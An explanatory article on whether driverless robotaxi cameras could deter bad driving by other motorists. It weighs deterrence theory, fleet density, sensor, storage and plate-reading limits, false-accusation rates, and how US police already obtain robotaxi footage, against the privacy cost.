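# Driverless-car cameras as a deterrent to bad driving, and their cost to privacy

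## The idea that driverless cars could deter bad driving

In a driverless car, also called an autonomous vehicle, no human driver is responsible for the driving. Most driverless cars people now see in traffic are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers and usually belong to a company's fleet. The company that runs the fleet, called the operator, also holds the recordings its cars make.

A driverless car has to film the street to drive, so it also records how other people drive. Several writers have concluded that this could deter bad driving, because some drivers would stop running red lights if they expected a robotaxi's recording to lead to a fine or a higher insurance premium. Others object that the cameras put everyone on the street under surveillance, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. No published study seems to have measured whether driverless cars deter bad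 driving, so the argument so far rests on theory and on evidence from other kinds of camera.

### A red light in Phoenix

In June 2022 Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi operator Waymo, posted a short clip from Phoenix, Arizona. In the clip, a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat approaches a junction on a green light. A truck comes from the right, running a red light. The Waymo slows to a stop and the truck goes through.

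Wessling (2022), in *Watch Waymo avoid a truck running a red light*, described the equipment that made this possible: cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), which cover 360 degrees around the car and have a range of more than three football fields. Waymo puts the range at nearly three, and says its software can tell pedestrians, stop lights and stop signs apart. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) cites the company's website as saying that a car has as many as 29 cameras. So the equipment registered the truck, its path and the state of at least one traffic light. With a legible number plate, that would be most of what anyone would need to accuse the driver.

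The operator could learn of the offence first, and then anyone on Twitter could, because Dolgov posted the clip to show off the car's reactions. Wessling's account doesn't suggest that anyone looked for the truck's driver. The police could have asked Waymo for the footage, as they do in serious criminal cases, but a near miss gives them little reason to, and no insurer had a claim to settle.

More people learn about bad driving when it causes a crash. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a collision in San Francisco on the night of 3 November 2023. A driver fleeing the Highway Patrol ran a red light, hit a driverless Waymo and the car beside it, and then struck two pedestrians on the sidewalk. Waymo reported the crash to the federal road-safety regulator, as required, and the Highway Patrol investigated. The truck driver in Phoenix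 also ran a red light, but luck and good braking prevented a crash, so nobody filed a report.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who sees the Phoenix clip might easily conclude that people will drive better around robotaxis. That conclusion assumes three separate claims: that the cars record offences, that the recordings reach someone who can penalise the driver, and that drivers behave better as a result.

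The clip shows that a robotaxi can record an offence, but not how much footage an operator keeps. A car can react to a truck and discard the data a moment later. In *Cars and second order consequences* (March 2017), the technology analyst Benedict Evans acknowledged that driverless cars might not save and upload everything they film, but said they could.

Before a recording can lead to a penalty, a person or software has to find the offence among millions of miles of uneventful video. Someone then has to link the vehicle to a person and send the evidence to a police force that is willing to act on it, or to an insurer that can match the plate to a policy. In Phoenix, many people saw the recording, but there are no reports that it reached anyone with the power to fine the driver.

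Penalties can occur without improving driving, and driving can improve without penalties. If police fined every driver whom a robotaxi filmed but nobody knew where the evidence came from, drivers would have no reason to behave differently near robotaxis. If police fined no one but drivers believed otherwise, driving might still improve, at least until drivers learned the truth. People may also change their behaviour simply because they know they are being watched, whether or not a penalty can follow, which is known as the observer effect. Recording, penalties and better driving therefore each need separate evidence, but much of the writing on the subject shows only that the cars record and assumes the rest.

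### The case for deterrence

*L.A. drivers are terrible*, a Los Angeles Times column from December 2016, makes the optimistic case most plainly. After a slow collision dented the columnist's car, the two drivers gave their insurers different stories, and the photographs on their phones didn't show who was right. The columnist resolved to buy a dashcam, a camera on the dashboard that films the road, partly to have evidence for the next dispute and partly in the hope that "simply having one will make other drivers be better people."

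The columnist supports the idea with three observations. Drivers stop on yellow at junctions with a red-light camera, and they slow down on the freeway when a patrol car is parked at the roadside. In Rialto, California, an early study of police body cameras found that officers used force less often with the camera on, and that suspects were less abusive. The columnist then imagines someone who hits a parked car, notices its dashcam, and reconsiders driving off.

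These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Red-light cameras and patrol cars are both part of a system that issues tickets, so a driver who slows for them may only be avoiding a fine. Only the body-camera example comes close to isolating the effect of being watched, and the column makes that finding conditional on larger studies. A private dashcam has no ticketing system behind it, and most drivers can't see whether the car in front has one. The parked-car example is the best, because the victim of a hit-and-run has a strong motive to hand over the video.

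Lance Eliot, who writes about AI for general readers, applied the idea to driverless cars in an essay on self-driving cars that "snitch". The main difference between a robotaxi and the columnist's dashcam is that a robotaxi company, with a whole fleet, trained staff and stored video, could report bad driving routinely. A robotaxi is also easy to recognise in traffic, unlike a dashcam.

### What deterrence theory predicts

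Deterrence, in the sense that criminologists use, is the avoidance of an offence because the person expects a penalty. The theory goes back to the eighteenth century and traditionally turns on how certain, how swift and how severe the punishment is. The economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated a would-be offender as someone considering a gamble, whose expected utility is

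$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

Here $Y$ stands for what the person has if the offence succeeds, $f$ for the cost of the punishment in money terms, $p$ for the probability of punishment, and $U$ for how much the person values each outcome. The person offends if the result of the formula is higher than the value of obeying the law.

A risk-neutral driver who would save a minute by running a red light, and who values that minute at a dollar, will be deterred by a $200 fine if the chance of being fined, $p$, is more than 1 in 200. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected fine is two cents, and a legislature would have to set the fine above $10,000 to deter this driver without raising that chance.

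Doubling a fine usually deters people less than doubling the chance of having to pay it, though in theory the two should have the same effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that certainty of punishment deters people than that severity does. He attributed the effect mainly to the chance that the police catch the offender, rather than to what happens in court afterwards. The usual explanation is that people give little thought to a penalty they don't expect to receive, however large. The argument for swift punishment is similar, since a driver is less likely to connect a fine that arrives months later with running a red light, but researchers have tested swiftness far less.

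This is why cameras look promising as a deterrent. They raise the certainty of punishment, which is the probability $p$ that a given offence leads to a penalty, without changing the size of the fine. But only perceived certainty, the driver's own estimate of $p$, can change what the driver does, and that estimate may be far from the true value. A driver who has never heard of anyone getting a ticket from a robotaxi may put the chance at zero, and a driver who has read one alarming headline may put it much too high.

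Criminologists also separate general deterrence, which works on everyone who knows of the threat, from specific deterrence, which works on people already penalised. For driverless cars, general deterrence needs publicity and some cases to publicise, while specific deterrence needs drivers to be penalised. The driver of the red truck presumably has not been.

Not every driver weighs the risk of being caught. The driver in San Francisco ran the light with the Highway Patrol already in pursuit, and can hardly have thought that risk was low. Someone already fleeing the police has little to fear from one more traffic ticket. Drunk, panicking or inattentive drivers don't weigh the risk either, and a camera will do little to deter a driver who never noticed the red light.

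### How many robotaxis there are

Certainty depends on a camera being there, so fleet size matters. Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) also gave an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reported service in 15 US cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities at the start of September, when service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

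Tesla comes next, with a fleet that had passed 1,300 vehicles by early December, according to a count from crowd-sourced and public data cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Most operate in Texas and Florida. The Texas register alone listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos in mid-November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), but a car can be registered without having carried a passenger. Miles driven are a better guide to how much street the cameras cover. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla's best week came to 558,000.

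Using state filings, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider. Robotaxis need their cameras even when empty, so ride counts understate how much they film.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reports that it is present in 30 cities worldwide and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which does not give a fleet size. Some of those cities are still at the testing stage. In Wuhan, long its showcase, the service suspended commercial rides after a number of cars stopped abnormally in late March, and it had only partly resumed them by November, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026).

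Waymo does not publish its city-by-city numbers, but Bloomberg has estimated them, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed the estimates in September. Dividing the number of cars by the service area gives a rough density.

| City | Waymo cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | about 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | about 2.9 |
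| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | about 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | about 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | about 0.8 |

Even if every robotaxi in Los Angeles were out at once, there would be about three per square kilometre, an area with many junctions. Wessling cites a US Department of Transportation figure of one red-light runner about every 20 minutes at urban intersections. If that rate holds for a single junction, 72 drivers run the light there each day. Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that a robotaxi passes every 20 minutes and has a clear view of the junction for 20 seconds. Robotaxis would then have the junction in view for one sixtieth of the time and record about one of the 72. If one recording in ten reaches the police and half of those lead to a fine, there would be a fine every two or three weeks, and the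 chance of being fined for running the light would be 1 in 1,200. A fixed camera records its junction all day, which helps to explain why such cameras can change driving where they are installed.

When a driver can see the robotaxi, the chance of being recorded is close to 1, and on the same assumptions the chance of a fine rises to 1 in 20. So the theory predicts a modest effect at today's densities. Drivers who know about the scheme should behave near a robotaxi and carry on as before elsewhere, much as they do with a patrol car. For a wider effect, camera cars would have to be so numerous or so inconspicuous that a driver could never be sure none were in view. Waymo's planned fivefold growth would bring that closer, though much of it will go into new cities rather than add cars in the old ones.

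### Who ends up in the recordings

The deterrence argument concerns other drivers. They are the easiest people to identify because their vehicles carry number plates. The state also already licenses and polices driving. The cameras record these drivers' passengers too, who have no part in any offence.

Pedestrians and cyclists would gain most from better driving because they come off worst in collisions. But they carry no number plates, so identifying them usually requires an image of their face, and Evans expected police to run facial recognition on footage from passing cars. They also did not agree to be filmed or identified. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently out of anger that police could use the video. Michigan Public found no evidence that police had done so, but perceived surveillance, like the perceived certainty of being caught, can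 affect behaviour even when the perception is wrong.

Robotaxi passengers face cameras and microphones inside the cabin. They chose the ride, but Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT, told Michigan Public that they most likely aren't fully told how the operator will use the data. In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and contacted the police about the two 15-year-olds inside, whom police accused of drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, defended some supervision of riders in the same report, comparing it to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror. That may be a fair defence of protecting the seats, but an operator could deter bad driving by others without recording the cabin.

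### The case against

Evans called the driverless car "a moving panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell and no prisoner could tell when the guard was looking. The comparison gives considerable support to the idea that the cars could deter bad driving, since Bentham's prisoners were supposed to behave because they might be watched. But Evans added that the cars would also watch things unrelated to driving. By about 2030, Evans suggested, police investigating a crime would collect sensor data from every car that had passed, or ask whether any car nearby had detected something suspicious.

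*Self-driving cars offer huge benefits—but have a dark side*, a leading article in The Economist in March 2018, used the same image and warned that in authoritarian hands the cars could become "a powerful means of social control". Part of that warning concerns cameras, but much of it is about who decides where people may travel once robotaxis have replaced private cars. A ban on sharing footage would not address that second concern.

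Chris Gilliard, then a fellow at the Social Science Research Council, objected to the recording itself, telling Bloomberg that the cars are "essentially surveillance cameras on wheels" (quoted in Schneier, 2023, *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*). Gilliard argued that people should be able to go about their day without surveillance unless someone suspects them of a crime, and that each new device takes away a little of that freedom. This objection would largely still apply if a robotaxi reported only the offence and deleted the rest, as a defender of deterrence might propose, because the car has to film everyone before any software can decide who has offended.

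The objection closest to the deterrence proposal comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Its *A New Implication of Cellphone Video* discussed an app, in use in parts of California, that paid $5 for each approved video of someone texting at the wheel. The writer, a cyclist, calls such drivers a mortal threat and accepts that Americans have a constitutional right to film in public, but worries about what the bounty could lead to. The app's makers said that it did not "currently" support speeding violations, which the ACLU took as a hint that it might later cover more offences, perhaps even broken tail lights and jaywalking. The next step would be cars whose built-in cameras spot violations and send the video to the authorities with no human involved. Privacy scholars call this kind of mutual watching "Little Brother" surveillance, and fear that it could become as oppressive as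 the Big Brother kind.

The ACLU also warned that people with a grudge might fake evidence, and that people with prejudices might report some groups more than others. These concerns apply less to a robotaxi fleet, whose cars would film whoever drove past. But the fleet's routes follow demand for rides, so drivers in some neighbourhoods would face far more cameras than drivers elsewhere. The video could also expose lawful secrets, and the ACLU gives the examples of a closeted teenager going to a gay rights meeting and a battered spouse arranging an escape. People in such positions may give up the journey rather than risk being filmed, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

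Tesla can already load software into its customers' cars to find scenes it wants for training. Brad Templeton, who blogs as brad (2019), imagined the police asking to load a search of their own when a child goes missing. Few people would refuse that request. The same capability could be used to find a red truck that ran a light in Phoenix, and anyone trying to deter such drivers by making punishment more certain would have good reason to use it.

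## From a recording to a penalty, step by step

For Waymo to get the driver who ran the red light in Phoenix fined, its software would have had to follow the truck through the junction, work out that the truck's light was red, and read the number plate, all reliably enough to serve as proof. Robotaxis already follow other vehicles very well, because they couldn't drive otherwise. They are much less well equipped to read plates and gather proof, neither of which helps them drive.

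### What the sensors measure

Waymo's 29-camera cars are Jaguar I-PACEs, according to the company. Its newer system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and can see up to 500 metres around the car (Waymo, 2024, *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*). The newer cars still record at least as much detail. Each new camera has a 17-megapixel sensor, and the higher resolution lets fewer cameras cover the same surroundings (Waymo, 2026, *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*).

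Cameras can read traffic lights and number plates, but they measure distance poorly. Lidar measures distance to within centimetres but can't tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, even in darkness or snow. To accuse someone of speeding, an operator would want the speed from lidar or radar and the plate from a camera, and would have to show that both belonged to the same car. Waymo already matches lidar distances to camera images for driving.

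### What the car keeps

The car's onboard software processes sensor data as it arrives. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes software called middleware, which passes the data to separate tasks and ranks those tasks by urgency. Braking for a pedestrian has a strict deadline, but a search for other people's offences could wait until the car was back at the depot, if the car still had the data.

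The company may not keep the recording, because storage is expensive. Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Car Tests Are Taking In Too Much Data* (2023), relaying a report in Wired, put the output of one Waymo Jaguar at 1,100 gigabytes an hour. Each hour's data would cost $22 a month to store on Amazon's cloud, so 12 hours of data from 1,000 such cars would cost $264,000 a month. Companies had begun to keep less. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said that only 1% of its San Francisco driving data contained useful information, according to the Swedish mobility programme Drive Sweden.

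But a traffic offence lasts only seconds. By Jalopnik's figures, ten seconds of complete sensor data take up about three gigabytes and cost six cents a month to store. An operator that can't afford to keep everything could easily afford to keep the offences, if software picked them out before the car overwrote the recording. Developers also have reasons to keep some of them. A truck running a red light in front of a robotaxi is a good test of the driving software, which is presumably why the Phoenix clip survived.

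Operators say little about how long they keep exterior video. Waymo (2026) promises in its *Waymo Services Privacy Policy* to keep personal data no longer than "reasonably necessary" but gives no number of days. Nuro, which develops delivery vehicles and robotaxis, also says "as long as reasonably necessary" in its *Privacy Policy*. In the European section of its policy, Waymo acknowledges that its cars may capture faces and licence plates. The robotaxi company Motional, in its *Vehicle User Privacy*, lists licence plates among the things its exterior sensors may record.

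MOIA's *Privacy Policy on Video Data Recording in the Context of Test Drives* (2026) allows MOIA, a Volkswagen company, and the British developer Wayve to keep video from their test drives for up to 15 years. They leave faces and number plates unblurred because software trained on pixelated people might fail to recognise real ones. The bus company First Bus overwrites its footage after at most 31 days unless an investigation is under way, according to its *CCTV and Audio Privacy Notice*.

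California has a firmer rule for collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. It requires manufacturers to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a crash and keep it for three years. A near miss doesn't trigger this requirement. The department may ask for plots of distance and relative speed, and for camera footage "with target tracking representations", meaning the marks that the software places on other road users. Officials can therefore ask to see how the car tracked everyone else.

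Even stored footage can be hard to search. MOIA says it has no way to find images of a specific vehicle or person in its database. People in Britain who think a Waymo car filmed them can use a form to request about 30 seconds of blurred video, but they must give the precise place, date and time. An operator can probably retrieve footage of one junction at 8.05 on Tuesday much more easily than it can find every recording of one red truck. An enforcement scheme could avoid the search by flagging offences as they happen.

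### Following a car and measuring its speed

In each camera image and lidar sweep, the software draws a box around every vehicle. It predicts where each box should be a fraction of a second later and looks for a similar box near that spot. A series of matched boxes is called a track. When a truck passes behind a bus, the track may break off, or the software may attach it to a different truck on the other side. A robotaxi can still drive safely after such a mix-up if it avoids both trucks, but a fine would go to the wrong person.

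The simplest estimate of speed is the distance between two positions on the track, divided by the time between them. A car that moves 10 metres in half a second is travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. If lidar gets each position wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the speed estimate is off by less than 1 mph. With a camera, a 5% error in the distance to a car 50 metres ahead would be 2.5 metres, and two such errors in opposite directions would put the speed estimate off by more than 22 mph.

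Averaging over many images shrinks that error considerably. Still, *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of camera methods, concluded that the accuracy needed for enforcement is hard to reach because cameras are inherently poor at measuring distance. This limitation matters for Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras and have no lidar.

Radar measures speed more directly, but only along the line between the radar and the other vehicle:

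$$v_r = v\cos\theta$$

Here $v$ is the other vehicle's true speed, $\theta$ is the angle between its direction of travel and that line, and $v_r$ is the part of its speed that the radar measures after the software subtracts the robotaxi's own motion. For a car coming straight toward the robotaxi, $v_r$ equals $v$. For a truck crossing at a right angle, $v_r$ is close to zero however fast the truck is going, so the software has to work out the truck's speed from its positions instead.

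Waymo has used its fleet to measure other drivers' speeds on a large scale. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023), a ten-day study of San Francisco and Phoenix, found vehicles speeding up to 47% of the time, some by more than 25 mph. Government Technology reported that the data covered hundreds of thousands of vehicles and came from the function the cars use to predict what human drivers will do. Campolettano and colleagues (2025) then collected more than a million observations of vehicles in the two cities. They measured oncoming traffic, presumably because a robotaxi that keeps to the limit also slows the cars behind it. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) put the share of human drivers who were speeding at 33% to 49%, depending on the type of road.

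Waymo could detect speeding if it chose to. But a fine would depend on a single measurement, and both studies used aggregated and anonymised data. An average over a million observations can be accurate even when many of the individual measurements are a few miles an hour out.

### Recognising an offence

Once the software has a track, it can compare the track with a rule. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) wrote traffic laws for highways and junctions in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at which times. Simplified, the rule about red lights would be

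$$\text{always}\;(\text{vehicle crosses the stop line} \rightarrow \text{its light is not red})$$

and any moment at which the statement is false is a possible offence. The monitor was meant for a driverless car's own behaviour, but on highway data it could check any vehicle. It had trouble telling a lane change from the start of an overtake on the basis of a vehicle's movements alone, which is a problem when different rules apply to the two.

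Detecting traffic violations doesn't require video. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022) computed breaches of speed limits and safe following distances from tracks that Waymo had released for research, and found more severe breaches of the distance rule. It aimed to help driverless cars drive more like people. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) used data from cars' sensors and from drones to identify human habits that driverless cars shouldn't copy. Software for either purpose can tolerate a fair number of errors in the data.

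In the Phoenix case, the Waymo had a green light, from which its software could infer that the truck's light was red. But signals face the drivers who have to obey them, so a robotaxi on the cross street may never film the other driver's light. A fixed red-light camera avoids this problem by photographing the offender from behind, with the signal in the picture.

Some offences also depend on circumstances that a track doesn't contain. A driver might cross a red light because a police officer waved the car through, and in most of the United States drivers are allowed to turn right on red after stopping. Phone use leaves no reliable trace in a car's movements, so a camera would need a clear view through the windscreen to prove it.

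### Reading the plate and finding the driver

A plate reader finds the plate in the image, corrects for the angle, reads the characters and checks that they form a valid number. It commonly needs about 100 pixels across the plate. A 17-megapixel image is roughly 5,000 pixels wide. If that width covers a 90-degree view, an American plate 30 centimetres wide fills about 75 pixels at 10 metres and only 15 at 50 metres, which is far too few. With a narrower 30-degree lens, the plate would fill nearly 60 pixels at 50 metres. These angles are illustrative, since Waymo doesn't say how far away its cameras can read a plate. Motion blur, dirt and headlights make plates harder to read. But the software needs only one good image from anywhere on the car's track, so it can read the plate as the car passes even if the offence happened 40 metres away.

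Arizona, Georgia and Florida require only a rear license plate. The oncoming cars whose speeds Waymo measured in Phoenix therefore had no front plate, and a robotaxi would have to read the rear plate after they had passed.

The plate identifies the vehicle's registered owner, who may not have been driving. New York sends its camera fines to the owner and puts no points on anyone's licence. In Britain the owner must tell the police who was driving or face a separate penalty. Arizona's camera tickets go to the driver, so the evidence has to show the driver's face. A robotaxi there would need to record the front of the car for the face and the back for the plate.

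The police may have a clear recording of an offence and still not know who was driving. The Los Angeles police obtained Waymo video of a human-driven car hitting a pedestrian and leaving, then published it to ask the public to identify the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

Operators haven't set up their systems to supply names either. Waymo has described its exterior systems as "not designed to use this data to identify individual people". Uber collects street video to help other companies develop driverless cars. Its contracts forbid those companies to identify or profile anyone in the video, according to Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*. A reporting scheme would still be possible, but Uber would have to rewrite its contracts, and Waymo would have to add a way of identifying people to systems that it says weren't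 designed for that.

### What police and courts need

The proof required depends on the penalty. A prosecutor has to prove a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt, while a city that sends the owner a civil fine usually has to meet a lower standard. In either case, someone has to confirm where and when the recording was made, that it is complete, and that nobody has altered it. A driver can do this for a dashcam recording, but a robotaxi has no driver, so an employee of the operator would have to vouch for the system.

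A speeding charge needs more evidence. Police test their radar guns and fixed cameras against a known standard and keep the certificates, so that a court can trust the readings. A robotaxi's estimate of another car's speed comes from software that the operator updates frequently. The operator would have to show which version was running that day and how large its errors were, and a good defence lawyer would ask to examine the software. Running a red light and making an illegal turn are therefore better candidates for penalties than speeding, because a magistrate can see them on the video.

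Recordings also have to be reviewed quickly. In England and Wales, the police must normally warn a driver within 14 days of the offence that they intend to prosecute for speeding or running a red light, so a clip first reviewed after three weeks is too late for that warning.

An insurer doesn't have to prove an offence in criminal court before raising a premium, though insurance law may limit the evidence it can use.

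Finally, someone has to send the recording. Waymo's privacy policy allows disclosure in response to legal demands and, where the law permits, to protect the rights, property or safety of "others". The provision on protecting others might let Waymo volunteer a video of dangerous driving, but there is no sign that it routinely does so for traffic offences.

### How likely a penalty would be

No one has measured how often a robotaxi fleet would catch an offender, so the figures here are hypothetical. They assume 1,000 robotaxis spread evenly but at random over 3,000 km of street, each with a useful view of 50 metres in either direction. A fleet of 1,000 is close to the current estimate for Los Angeles, where Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action* reported only about 300 Waymos in June 2025.

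Each robotaxi covers 0.1 km of street. The average number with any given spot in view is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.1}{3{,}000} \approx 0.033$$

and the probability that at least one of them has it in view is $1 - e^{-0.033}$, or about 3.3%. Suppose that the software detects 80% of the offences in view, that the plate is readable in 60% of those cases, and that half of the resulting recordings lead to a report and a penalty. Then the chance of a penalty for one offence is

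$$0.033 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. That sounds negligible, but a driver who commits ten offences a week commits 520 a year and would get about four penalties. Even that driver would have a 70% chance of getting through any given month without one. The earlier example of a single junction gave a much lower chance, 1 in 1,200, mainly because it assumed that only one recording in ten reached the police.

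The last factor is the most doubtful. If nobody reports offences, it is zero, and so is the product, however many cameras there are and however good the software is. That seems to be roughly the situation today for routine traffic offences. One half is probably too high for any sizeable scheme. In a city with a million drivers who each committed ten offences a week, the fleet would produce about 157,000 usable recordings every week. To reach one half, police would have to turn half of those recordings into penalties, and few forces could process nearly that many by hand. They would choose the worst cases, and the chance of a penalty for an ordinary offence would fall well below 0.8%.

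Robotaxis also cluster where the passengers are. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 work on 600 km of central streets, and the other 200 cover the remaining 2,400 km. On the same assumptions, the chance of a penalty is about 3% per offence in the centre and 0.2% outside it. The driver with ten offences a week would get 15 or 16 penalties a year by driving only in the centre, and about one by driving only in the outskirts. If offences are spread evenly over all the streets, clustering slightly lowers the number the fleet records, because several robotaxis will sometimes film the same offence. Clustering helps if bad driving is concentrated in the same busy streets, but it does little about someone who speeds on an empty suburban road at night.

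### How many accusations would be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real offences it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cars it does not flag. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a fleet observes 10 million cars and that its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The software would flag only one innocent car in a thousand, but whether that is good enough depends on how common the offence is.

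| Share of cars offending | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,600,000 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 92% |

The bottom two rows have nearly the same number of false flags because almost everyone is innocent in both, but the number of offenders differs. When only 1,000 of the 10 million cars have offended, the software produces 900 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones. For only 1% of flags to be wrong when an offence is this rare, the software could flag no more than about one innocent car in 1.1 million.

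The top row is close to what Waymo found for speeding. Nearly all the flags would be right, but there would be 3.6 million of them. The row also makes the software look better than it would be, because it is based on every innocent driver having the same chance of a false flag. A driver doing 29 mph in a 30 mph zone is far more likely to get one than a driver doing 20. Police usually deal with this by ignoring drivers who are only slightly over the limit, and a robotaxi scheme would need a wider margin if its measurements were less accurate.

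The bottom row applies to rare, serious offences, such as driving the wrong way down a street. These are also the offences people would most want a robotaxi to report.

### What human review can fix

The obvious remedy is to have a person watch every clip before anyone is fined. A reviewer can see that the driver was making way for an ambulance, or that the software mistook two trucks for one. Checking the make and colour of the car against the registration record will catch many misread plates.

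Suppose reviewers reject 95% of the false flags and keep 98% of the correct ones. For the offence that 1% of drivers commit, the share of accused drivers who are innocent falls from 10% to about 0.6%, which may be tolerable if people can appeal. For the offence that one driver in 10,000 commits, the share is still 36%, down from 92%. A second reviewer would reject less than 95% of the remaining false flags, because both reviewers would be watching the same video and could make the same mistake.

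At two minutes a clip, reviewing the flags for the rare offence would take about 360 hours, and reviewing those for the 1% offence about 3,300. The speeding flags would take 120,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for around 60 people. Reviewers under that sort of pressure tend to approve whatever the software suggests.

A reviewer can't correct some errors. A person can't tell from a video whether a car was doing 38 mph or 43, and has to accept the software's figure. A reviewer also can't catch offences that the software missed, or see who was driving when the windscreen reflects the sky. If someone has copied another car's plate onto a car of the same model, the check against the registration record will confirm the wrong owner.

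People can also misread what they see. In the San Mateo case, according to Michigan Public, the police were told that a "firearm" was being shot from a moving vehicle, when the teenagers had toy guns, and officers made a high-risk stop. That alert concerned passengers and an apparent emergency, so there was no time for a second opinion. A traffic fine is less urgent, which leaves time for another review and for the accused to ask to see the video. But the operator then has to keep the clip, including its images of everyone else in view, until the last appeal is over.

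## How police obtain robotaxi footage now

Police in the United States have been getting video from robotaxi companies since at least 2019. They usually ask after a serious crime, when they know what happened and roughly where, but not who did it. No known request has been about an ordinary traffic offence.

### A hit-and-run in Chandler

On the evening of 12 April 2019, a black Jeep Patriot hit a 32-year-old man riding in a bike lane in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The driver paused, then left. The man had a broken leg and head injuries, and hospital staff thought he might die. Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020) uses the police report to trace the investigation.

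Police first checked video from a nearby house, which showed a damaged black Jeep, but nobody could read the plate. Officers looked for Jeep Patriots in the area and ruled out every one they found. A public appeal brought no useful tips.

On 7 May Detective Brandon Ynclan drafted a search warrant for Waymo's video, and a county judge signed it. Ynclan didn't know whether a Waymo had been near the collision, so the warrant required the company to find out. It covered every Waymo van within about one square mile between 6 and 6.30 that evening, and was mainly for video of black Jeep Patriots.

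Waymo's video arrived on 22 May, 15 days after the warrant and 40 days after the collision. One of the company's vans had been driving east on Ray Road when a Jeep matching the description passed it. The cameras did not record the plate or anything else that would identify the Jeep. In July Ynclan obtained a second warrant, for Google to identify account holders who had been in the area. Google hadn't answered by November, when the police suspended the case for lack of leads.

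A judge approved the warrant and Waymo found what looked like the right car, but the investigation failed because there was no legible plate. The case shows that Waymo was keeping some street video for at least 25 days in 2019 and could search it by place and time. The police spent nearly seven months on the case and used two warrants because a man had almost died, and they would be unlikely to do that for a driver who ran a red light.

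### More cities and more crimes

By 2022 the San Francisco police were training officers to treat driverless cars as a source of evidence. IoT World Today's *California Police Using Driverless Cars for Surveillance* (2022) describes a three-page training document, first reported by Vice, in which the department noted that the cars record continuously and could help with "investigative leads". Investigators had already used the cars this way several times, according to the document. The department also reminded officers that they couldn't cite a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

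In 2023 Bloomberg found search warrants for Waymo and Cruise video in court records from San Francisco and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The crimes, as Schneier quotes them, were a homicide, hit-and-runs, burglaries, aggravated assaults, a fatal collision and an attempted kidnapping. Police got the video soon after each warrant, but in a few cases police and lawyers told Bloomberg that it had played no part or was only a formality. In several others, Bloomberg couldn't find out whether prosecutors had used it.

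In April 2025, the Los Angeles police posted a Waymo video of a hit-and-run to YouTube, still marked "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", 404 Media reported. As in Chandler, the police had video of the car but did not know the driver's name.

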